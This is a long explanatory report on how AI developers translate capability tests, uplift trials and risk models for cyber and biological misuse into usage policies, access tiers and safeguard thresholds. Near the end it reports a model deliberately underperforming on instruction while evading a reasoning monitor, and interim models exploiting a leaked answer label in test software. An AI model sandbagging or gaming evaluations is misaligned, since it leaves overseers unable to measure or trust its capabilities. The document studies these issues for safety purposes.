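# Turning Technical Risk Evidence into Precise Rules for Dual-Use AI Capabilities

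## What has to be decided, and by whom

Developers of large AI models test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. They then have to turn the results into rules about what the model may do, for whom, and under what checks. Most of this work concerns biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for research, defence or attack.

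Cybersecurity is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) includes a sample request for a proof of concept, a small working demonstration that someone can exploit a particular software flaw. The flaw was already public. A security team wants such a demonstration to check that its repair holds, while an intruder wants it to get into systems whose owners have not made the repair. Both would word the request the same way, and the sample includes neither a purpose nor the owner of the system under test. The standard version of GPT-5.5 either stops at a warning about possible cybersecurity risk or declines to write the exploit and offers detection rules and a version check. For users in OpenAI's trusted access programme, which loosens some safeguards for people whose identity and work the company has checked, the model writes the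 exploit. Even for these users, it refuses a follow-up request to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a small group of specialists, carries out that request.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and did not build it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The three answers therefore differ mainly because the company applied three different rules to roughly the same ability. OpenAI has since tightened access for newer models. Its help page on the programme, now called Daybreak, reserves reduced refusals on the latest models for the higher access level. The default answer is unchanged in the public version of GPT-6 Astra, which also refuses to write proofs of concept, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

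### Dual use, threat models, uplift and error

A dual-use capability is a model ability that can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. When OpenAI launched trusted access, it gave the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step of a patch or of a break-in. Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI systems, wrote in its 2024 essay *Navigating Dual-Use* that the problem also exists in biology but is especially common in cybersecurity. Asking users for their reasons helps little, since anyone can claim to be testing their own system. Dual use also comes in degrees. In its account of the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic treats every security capability as dual-use to some extent and asks how much more each one offers attackers than defenders.

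To judge an answer, a developer needs a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. The opening request fits at least two: a novice who cannot write the exploit and gets the missing step from the model, and a practised criminal group that could write it unaided but saves some time. The age of the flaw matters in both, because an exploit is most useful to an attacker while few owners have patched their systems. Irregular suggests that a reasonable policy might refuse exploit scripts for newly public flaws and allow them for older ones.

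Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If an attacker had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would give an attacker nothing new. For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore aims to block the finding of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and regards finding the rest as low-risk.

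Any rule will produce both false positives, where safeguards block or flag a legitimate request, and false negatives, where they let a harmful one through. In *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, fdaudens describes a false positive with real consequences. Staff at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, were investigating the July 2026 attack on their own systems and gave the attack data to commercial models. The providers' filters misclassified this as a request for help with an attack, so the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's filters. Attackers can switch too, so blocking a request prevents less harm when an unfiltered model is good enough for the job.

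Irregular argues that nearly every policy on dual-use requests produces both false positives and false negatives, and that policy writers should explicitly weigh one against the other. Tightening a crude rule lowers false negatives and raises false positives. More information about the user or the request can reduce both.

Sometimes the filter works but the rule is wrong. Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content. Users objected that the ban also stopped policy research and civic education, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. The original ban was an example of over-restriction, where a rule forbids work it should allow, and a better filter would not have fixed it. Under-restriction is when a rule allows help it should forbid.

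### Four layers of rule

A developer writes rules at several levels, and they bind different people.

**Capability thresholds** bind the company. A threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, requires stronger safeguards. Companies set thresholds in safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they handle severe risks. OpenAI, for instance, strengthened its protections against misuse and its internal security because it judged that GPT-6 Astra can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Anthropic has two such frameworks. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework is for compliance with California's SB 53 and other regulation and covers cyber offence among other risks. These thresholds do not determine whether the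 model should answer the request for a proof of concept.

**The usage policy** is a published document that binds customers. It lists what they may not do with the model, and usually also sets penalties for breaking the rules and conditions on sensitive but lawful uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains prohibitions for everyone, requirements for high-risk uses such as medical or credit decisions, and guidelines for particular products such as consumer chatbots. The current version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November, group the prohibitions under aims such as protecting people and respecting privacy, and let users appeal if they think the company has made a mistake.

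The published wording is general. OpenAI forbids the compromise of another's system, "including malicious or abusive cyber activity". Whether that covers the opening request depends on whether an intruder or a security team sends it, so nobody could apply the rule from the text of the request alone. Anthropic's wording is more detailed but has the same problem. It bars users from finding or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner" and exempts authorised research, so the ban depends on a fact outside the conversation. Its section on weapons has no matching exemption for work on biological or chemical weapons. The difference makes sense because the owner of a server can consent to a test break-in, but nobody can give that kind of consent for a pathogen.

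**The enforcement policy** guides the people who train the model and build its classifiers, which automatically sort requests and answers into allowed and disallowed. It is more detailed than the usage policy, and companies publish little of it. When presenting its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, Anthropic mentions supplementary guidelines on matters such as cybersecurity requests. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Shany criticises the passage on those guidelines as very brief and abstract.

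The account of Fable 5's safeguards is a rare description of this layer. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It places exploit development in the high-risk dual-use category, where who is doing the work and under what authorisation determine whether the work is legitimate or harmful. It expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A professional tester with the owner's permission can therefore comply with the usage policy and still be blocked. Anthropic says in the policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

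**The terms of trusted access** bind users the company has vetted. They relax enforcement but keep the prohibitions. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the usage policy still applies in full and some activities remain prohibited for every member. OpenAI requires members to accept a policy against dual-use activity that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond the permission they hold. A company can also go further and waive the prohibition itself. OpenAI grants some partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies, and Anthropic may tailor use restrictions by contract for certain government customers.

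### Who does the work

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's safeguards team as made up of experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Their work starts with tests in which evaluators measure what a new model can do and, for cyber harm and weapons of mass destruction, assess uplift with government bodies and private companies. The evaluators pass on the results with the threat models needed to interpret them. Subject experts then judge what a real attacker could do with the capabilities measured. Outside specialists also help check the written rules, in what Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing. They name their concerns, and the model's output under difficult prompts shows whether the policy addresses them.

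Policy writers then use the experts' risk assessments to draft policy recommendations and work out guidelines with the enforcement team, according to one of Anthropic's job advertisements. Engineers turn the guidelines into training and classifiers with advice from specialists, and Anthropic has advertised for a cybersecurity expert to fill such an advisory role. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) at low cost and with little interference in harmless use. For each launch, Anthropic also wants a manager to make sure that the classifiers run on every platform while balancing capacity, performance and the user's experience. How strict a rule is in practice probably depends partly on that balance, and not only on what the policy writers intended.

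After release, enforcement staff investigate patterns of violation, warn users and close accounts. Threat-intelligence staff study the worst cases and look for misuse that the existing filters miss. Policy writers and engineers can use these findings to revise the rules and filters.

Executives decide whether to release a model. Anthropic sets out its decisions on continued development and deployment in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It shares them with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect some of the directors. Independent outsiders can also review the reports.

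The jobs overlap more than this sequence suggests. Anthropic has advertised a "dual hatted" post whose holder builds and runs cyber evaluations and is also responsible for policy boundaries. In another of its advertisements, copied on the job site Hirebase, one team handles capability evaluations, threat models and usage policies. These advertisements show what the company wanted to hire for, and daily practice may differ. If the work is done this way, the people who write the rule understand the tests well, but they are also judging their own evidence, which is a good reason to want outside reviewers.

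Evaluators gather evidence about what a model can do, and experts use it to estimate risk by asking who would use the ability and what it would add. The company compares the estimate with its threshold and decides whether the model needs stronger safeguards. Policy writers draw the boundary between allowed and forbidden help, engineers and enforcement staff apply it, and those who run trusted access make exceptions for users they have vetted. Staff then measure what the rule wrongly blocks and wrongly allows, and make corrections, which can be to any earlier step. If the rule blocks a defender's proof of concept, for example, the fix may be a better classifier, a clearer sentence in the policy or a lower estimate of uplift.

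### Why a test score does not settle the rule

A score alone does not settle whether to block or answer a request, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a fraction p of the people who send a certain request intend harm. Let H be the average harm added by answering one of them, and B the average benefit of answering a legitimate user. Blocking everyone is then better than answering everyone when pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + H). If H is 999 times B, blocking is better when more than one sender in a thousand intends harm.

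A capability test provides evidence about only part of H, because H also depends on what the attacker could have done without the model. It provides no evidence about p or B. OpenAI similarly writes that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user. Vetting users changes the answer because it lowers p without changing the model's score. The calculation relies on averages, which are a poor guide where one success could kill a great many people, as with biological weapons. It also omits the options between answering and blocking. Irregular lists several, such as answering while monitoring the user and answering only after verification.

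Even with good figures for all three quantities, someone would have to decide how much harm to accept for how much benefit. Anthropic says its usage policy strikes "an optimal balance" between the two but puts no number on either. For Fable 5, it prohibits some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading security software, because the potential for harm is so high. It allows much vulnerability finding, reasoning that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix, a view long held among security professionals. It also gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so the classifiers block more requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. Another developer could accept the same test results and choose a narrower margin. Irregular expects such differences because organisations vary in resources and risk tolerance.

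## From test results to an estimate of risk

A test score is the share of questions answered correctly or tasks completed. To turn it into an estimate of harm, evaluators have to work out who would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, and what damage would follow.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Knowledge tests are the cheapest evidence to collect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, covers four in biology. One consists of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote the questions, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied them. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, while the 36 experts SecureBio recruited for comparison averaged 22.1%. So the model has specialist knowledge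 and can apply it to a problem that an expert has described. A score on such a test can't show whether a novice could describe the problem, spot a wrong answer or carry out the advice by hand.

In agent tasks, the model works with software tools over many steps, and a program usually checks the outcome. ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests in the system card, covers 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code and the repair, and has to turn each flaw into a working attack. An exploit that works in the test is close to one that would work outside it, although the test omits some of a complete browser's defences. No biology test comes this close to the real task. SecureBio asked Astra to rebuild AI models from published biology papers. A helpful-only version, which had no refusal training, reached 83% of the published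 performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result shows skill at computer work, but making a pathogen also requires laboratory work.

Expert red-teamers try to get harmful help from a model, as an attacker would, and then judge how useful that help would be. On a SecureBio test of whether a model can help someone get past safety screening, Astra's helpful-only version gave the first answer to earn full marks. SecureBio's experts read the answer, raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice. Those doubts would not have been visible from the score alone. But experts know what to ask for, so they tend to find the most help a model can give, which may be far more than a beginner would get.

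Reports of actual misuse come from the companies that detect it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used a coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such cases prove that people really do what a threat model describes. They are weaker evidence of uplift, because nobody observed what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. They also don't show how often misuse happens, because a company knows only about the misuse it catches.

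A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and counting how many succeed in each group. It is the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly. It is also slow and expensive, and most public studies in biology have assessed only written plans.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what they describe as the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google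 DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Participants received safety training and four hours of practice with chatbots, but no instruction in laboratory technique. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

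The trial had far too few successes to show that the models gave no uplift. Four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the group without AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models that cut a novice's chances to about a quarter and with models that more than double them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and practised forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

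The opposite conclusion, that the trial demonstrated some uplift, rests on its secondary results. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059) and meets it only if the analysis excludes people who missed more than a few sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

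Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%. (The earlier interval, for finishing all three core tasks, also happens to end at 2.62.) The typical-task interval includes 1, so it does not establish an effect, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than one registered beforehand. These results suggest that mid-2025 models probably helped a little with a typical task, and that an average effect above about 2.6 times is unlikely.

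The transcripts suggest that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. The AI group was therefore no more likely to order the right things, though it placed its first orders sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models didn't help more despite their high scores on written tests. Novices may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, or they may not have known how to use the models well. If lack of practice was the problem, more experienced users would get more help from the same models.

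The trial has limits as an estimate of the worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as one. Participants were given an equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into a single project, so their work was easier than an attacker's. The models were also weaker than today's and had no specialised biological tools. OpenAI lists earlier laboratory trials among its evidence on GPT-6 Astra and accepts that further trials could change how it classifies the model.

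### From a capability to expected deaths

Suppose a trial did find a large effect. Someone would still have to work out how many more attacks to expect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, does this for one narrow threat model: up to five people, acting for no state or organisation, who release a virus that kills more than 10,000. He multiplies six numbers:

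1. the people who have the education and money to attempt it
2. the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, where they have to obtain materials and avoid detection
4. the share who try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the deaths if it does.

The first four differ by training, so Righetti estimates them separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else with enough money. The table shows his central estimates for a world without much help from AI, with their product in the last row.

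| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would also succeed in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 5.85 | 1.56 | 0.26 |

That makes 7.67 attacks in a thousand years, three quarters of them by the smallest group. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that comes to about 3,800 deaths a year. He reports 2,000 because he ran 100,000 simulations, varying every input over its range, and took the median.

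Next he supposes that AI meets two thresholds. In a trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts finds satisfactory. Righetti raises the laboratory success rates of the three groups to 40%, 11% and 1%, but leaves the real-world success rate unchanged. People who succeed in the laboratory without AI are probably unusually able, but he assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for the lower ability of those who succeed only with it. Assuming no new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises to about 1.05%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 12.75%, and deaths rise to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report estimated a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

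Part of the sevenfold increase comes from more attempts rather than greater ability. Righetti also doubles the rate at which science graduates and others try, reasoning that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. That is plausible, but no test of a model supports it. If the rates of trying are left unchanged, the same multiplication gives about 0.7%, between four and five times the baseline.

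The rate of trying matters even more when it is varied over its full range. Raising the biologists' rate tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per million per year (the top of Righetti's 90% range), increases their attacks from 5.85 to 58.5 per thousand years and the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.2%. That is higher than the total for the AI scenario, even though no AI is involved. Cutting the rate tenfold from 0.3 lowers the probability to 0.05%. Raising the science graduates' laboratory success tenfold, from 1% to 10%, increases the probability from 0.15% to only 0.43%. Uplift trials measure laboratory success, but no capability test measures the rate of trying, which has the larger effect here.

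Righetti rates the evidence for three of his inputs as low, including the rate of trying. He bases that rate partly on known attempts to obtain biological agents and partly on the frequency of other violence, such as assassination attempts on US presidents. Public records miss many plots. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. He also drew on the survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which covered 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. Some of their answers on this question were so high that he suspected a misunderstanding, and he treated the survey as an upper limit.

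The other two weak inputs are laboratory success and the chance of an epidemic. The experts' estimates of laboratory success span several orders of magnitude. The 20% chance of an epidemic is the rounded product of three judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The survey respondents split into two groups over whether such a virus exists.

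If Righetti's estimate of how often people attempt an attack is wrong by the same factor for everyone, the sevenfold increase in risk still holds, but the estimated death toll could be ten times too high or too low. If his estimate is too low only for the biologists, the increase is smaller. If they attempt attacks at a rate of 3 per million, AI multiplies the risk by less than three, because most attackers would then be the people who need the model least. A developer can therefore put more trust in the claim that such a model would raise this risk severalfold than in any estimate of deaths, but it needs the estimate of deaths to judge what a safeguard is worth.

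The trial by Hong and colleagues does not quite rule out an effect of 10 percentage points, the size that Righetti worries about. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 points lower than the other group's, but if the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to 17.3%, an increase of 10.7 points. The comparison is rough because the trial was shorter, its tasks were simpler, and its participants were paid and nearly always turned up. Righetti assumes that two thirds of would-be attackers who put in one month of work give up before the third month. He concludes that AI would have to speed novices up a great deal within three to six months to make a large difference.

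### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, object that many companies base their cyber thresholds only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with weak links to real-world evidence. They propose using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for an uncertain quantity, such as an attacker's skill or the success of an attack, and arrows run from each quantity to those it influences. Analysts give each quantity probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. When they enter a new finding at one point, the probabilities of related quantities change. Analysts can use test scores, red-team results and incident reports in the same diagram. The paper's case study is phishing, where AI can make deceptive messages more convincing, better targeted and more numerous, but can also help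 defenders. The researchers break these effects into measurable variables and combine them into an estimate of risk.

Unlike a row of multiplications, a network lets the inputs depend on one another. People who can do the laboratory work are probably better than average at everything else an attack requires, so Righetti raised his estimate of their real-world success by hand. A network would show that link as an arrow with its own probabilities, which others could inspect. But every arrow needs numbers, and nobody has data for many of them. Cybersecurity is a better place to try the method than biology, where no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so analysts can check some of the numbers against them.

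Bayesian reasoning also shows how much a single test result should count. In an invented example, evaluators think a new model has a 30% chance of giving real help with break-ins. Models that give such help pass a certain test 90% of the time, and other models pass it 40% of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it gives real help rises to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 49%. If every recent model passed, helpful or not, a pass would leave the probability at 30%.

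### How scores mislead

Evaluators call a test saturated when strong models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI suspects that two of its four biology knowledge tests are saturated, and it may retire them. It has already dropped two cybersecurity tests for this reason. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

Full marks on ExploitBench may also come partly from memory. Models train on public text, which includes accounts of old software flaws, and a score is contaminated when a model remembers something it was supposed to work out. In one task, Astra received the description of a flaw and its repair but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different public flaw and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI checked the result with a new set of flaws that became public between June and August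 2026, after the model's training data ends. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered two unknown flaws. Contamination may therefore have inflated the original score, but Astra can build exploits without relying on memory. An exploit recalled from memory can still do harm, but it is evidence of a different kind of help, which is probably less useful to a skilled attacker with a search engine.

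Sometimes a test gives away part of the answer. In a test of protein design, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. Exactly one did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. When OpenAI staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of Astra had worked it out from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". Knowing that only one candidate is right reduces the possible answers from 31 combinations to five, so a random guess is correct 20% of the time. OpenAI had used a score of 30% as a warning sign. The released model scored 0%, so the leak did not inflate its result, and the score alone would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI is retiring the test.

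Graders make mistakes too. OpenAI found that the public grader for one cyber test could not reliably trace an attack to the right flaw, which artificially limited scores. It is also dropping a DNA design test that used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers. A high score on that test could mean that Astra had learned to copy the other model's errors.

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI concludes that it would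 probably fail to catch covert sandbagging reliably, which makes a low score less reassuring.

### Refusals and helpful-only versions

Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines to answer a question about a dangerous experiment gets no credit even if it knows the answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge that rarely appears in print, Astra scored 63.3%, below the experts' 80%. OpenAI also reports a refusal-adjusted score of 90%, which counts every refusal or evasive answer as correct.

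The adjusted score is an upper limit, because it assumes the model knew the answer to every question it refused. A model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability. SecureBio instead leaves refusals out of the count. Astra's score on the 60 questions would then be about 86%, assuming it would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. Biology scores from two organisations can therefore be compared only after checking how each treats refusals.

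A helpful-only version makes most of this guesswork unnecessary. OpenAI uses one to test the most dangerous biological abilities, where it has trained the standard model to refuse. The two versions scored similarly on two of these tests. In predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the standard one 0.40. In predicting which viruses can enter which cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the standard one 0.42. OpenAI publishes results for both versions, which is sensible because removing refusals evidently does not guarantee a higher score.

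The helpful-only result is usually the better starting point for writing a rule. The standard model's refusals come from the old rule, so policy writers who took its low score as evidence that a subject is safe to open up would be relying on the restriction they were about to remove. Measuring how much help a user can get despite the safeguards requires separate tests of those safeguards.

### What a rule writer needs to receive

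Rule writers need findings that specify the actor, the step in the attack, the amount of help, the confidence in the estimate and the evidence that would change it. Results like "63% on a biology test" or even "some uplift" lack most of these details, so they are of little use for writing rules. The table restates two of the results above with all five details.

| | Building a virus | Writing exploits |
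|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices with a working laboratory | The model itself, working with software tools |
| Step | Typical laboratory tasks, one at a time | Turning a known browser flaw into a working attack |
| Help | About 1.4 times the success rate with the internet alone | Full marks on 41 older flaws; much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on recent ones |
| Confidence | Low that there is any effect; fairly high that the average is below 2.6 times | High that the model can do it; low on how much it adds for a given attacker |
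| What would change it | A larger trial, newer models or more practised users | A comparison with attackers who use other tools, or tests on complete, defended systems |
| Source | Hong and colleagues, models of mid-2025 | OpenAI, September 2026 |

This step needs the most care. In the laboratory trial, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but poor advice on assembling DNA. A policy writer told only that "the model helps with biology" would treat both tasks alike, and would probably restrict a lot of ordinary cell culture for little gain in safety.

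Evaluators should also mark which parts of an estimate they measured and which they assumed. In Righetti's scenario, they could measure the laboratory success rate in a trial, but the number of people who would try is a judgement with a hundredfold range. Someone who sees only the figure of 14,000 deaths a year cannot tell which parts were measured, or that most of the uncertainty would remain even with a better model test.

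## Setting a threshold when the evidence is unclear

Once a developer has estimated a risk, it has to decide at what point stronger safeguards become compulsory. The usual answer is an if-then commitment, under which a model with a certain capability must have certain protections, and the company delays release or further training until they are in place. The Carnegie Endowment published a primer on the idea in 2024, written by someone who had helped develop it. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until a model has the capability.

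Evaluators can't let novices try to build a real weapon with a model's help, so they use harmless stand-ins, like the laboratory trial with 153 novices, or much simpler tests of knowledge. Most of these are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test without deliberately underperforming almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Once models pass all the easy tests, a developer must either pay for a harder one or act without knowing whether the model has the ability.

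The Carnegie primer describes how a commitment can leave a buffer for unclear evidence by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near. Precautionary classification works similarly, since the company treats a model as past the threshold when it cannot show that the model is below it.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the wording, as of July, of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons of a known kind "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them.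 A well-funded team could then do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry they resemble Anthropic's pair. High covers help for novices with known threats. Critical covers help for experts with new and highly dangerous ones, and also a model that could run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without a person. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems with extra defences. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

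- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it.

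| Threshold | Words that a test can settle | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | "basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help", "serious potential" |
| CB-2 | almost none | "functionally substitute", "world-leading" |
| High, biology | "novice", tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" assistance |
| Critical, cyber | "functional", "zero-day" (a flaw unknown to the software's maker), "without human intervention" | "many", "hardened", "critical systems" |

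An exploit is functional if it runs. OpenAI can test for "without human intervention" by forbidding its experts to give the model any ideas, as it did with Astra. But the definition has no number for "many". Two testers can also disagree about whether a target was hardened, because software makers ship the same product with different defences.

"Significantly help" is even harder to interpret. One reader could call the estimated 1.4-fold improvement in the novice trial significant, and another could object that the trial found no gain in completing the core tasks together. The wording of CB-1 allows either reading. Righetti's bioterrorism scenario contains a more exact alternative, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory. Applying that threshold would require a large, expensive trial, and a model that raised the share by nine points would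 fall below the threshold while being almost as dangerous. Vague wording lets experts consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but it also makes it easier for a company to reach the conclusion it prefers.

A threshold also depends on its baseline. For High in biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so help that every rival's model already gives still counts. This stops the threshold from drifting upwards as the whole industry improves. The drawback is that crossing the threshold is weak evidence of how much harm a safeguard would prevent today. A separate clause addresses this by letting OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it admits the change publicly, and it stays more protective than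 the other developer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2024, called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and included one for similar help with weapons. At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular protections to particular levels, while Google would choose protections case by case and planned to tie them to levels in a later version. If a model reached a warning score before the protections were ready, Google could pause work on it or add more precise tests to make sure it did not pass the actual threshold without those protections.

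### Choosing an indicative threshold

Nobody can test for "meaningful" assistance directly, so OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached a capability threshold. Under the framework, the model's scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior people from across OpenAI. The group considers all the evidence, including doubts about the tests. It can then recommend treating the capability threshold as crossed, find that the model falls short, or ask for deeper work such as a laboratory trial. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

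OpenAI based its cut-offs for High in biology on the scores of human experts. On the virology test, an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile and used it as the cut-off. Astra scored 55.8%. On a test about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, the cut-off is 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts, and Astra scored 48.4%. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so a different 12 could easily have moved the cut-off by several points.

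Astra passed the cut-off on three of the four tests, in one case only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI therefore treats the model as High as a precaution. However, OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated. Without them, Astra passed one of the two remaining tests. That result doesn't establish that the model gives novices meaningful help, but it doesn't rule it out either, which is enough for a precautionary classification.

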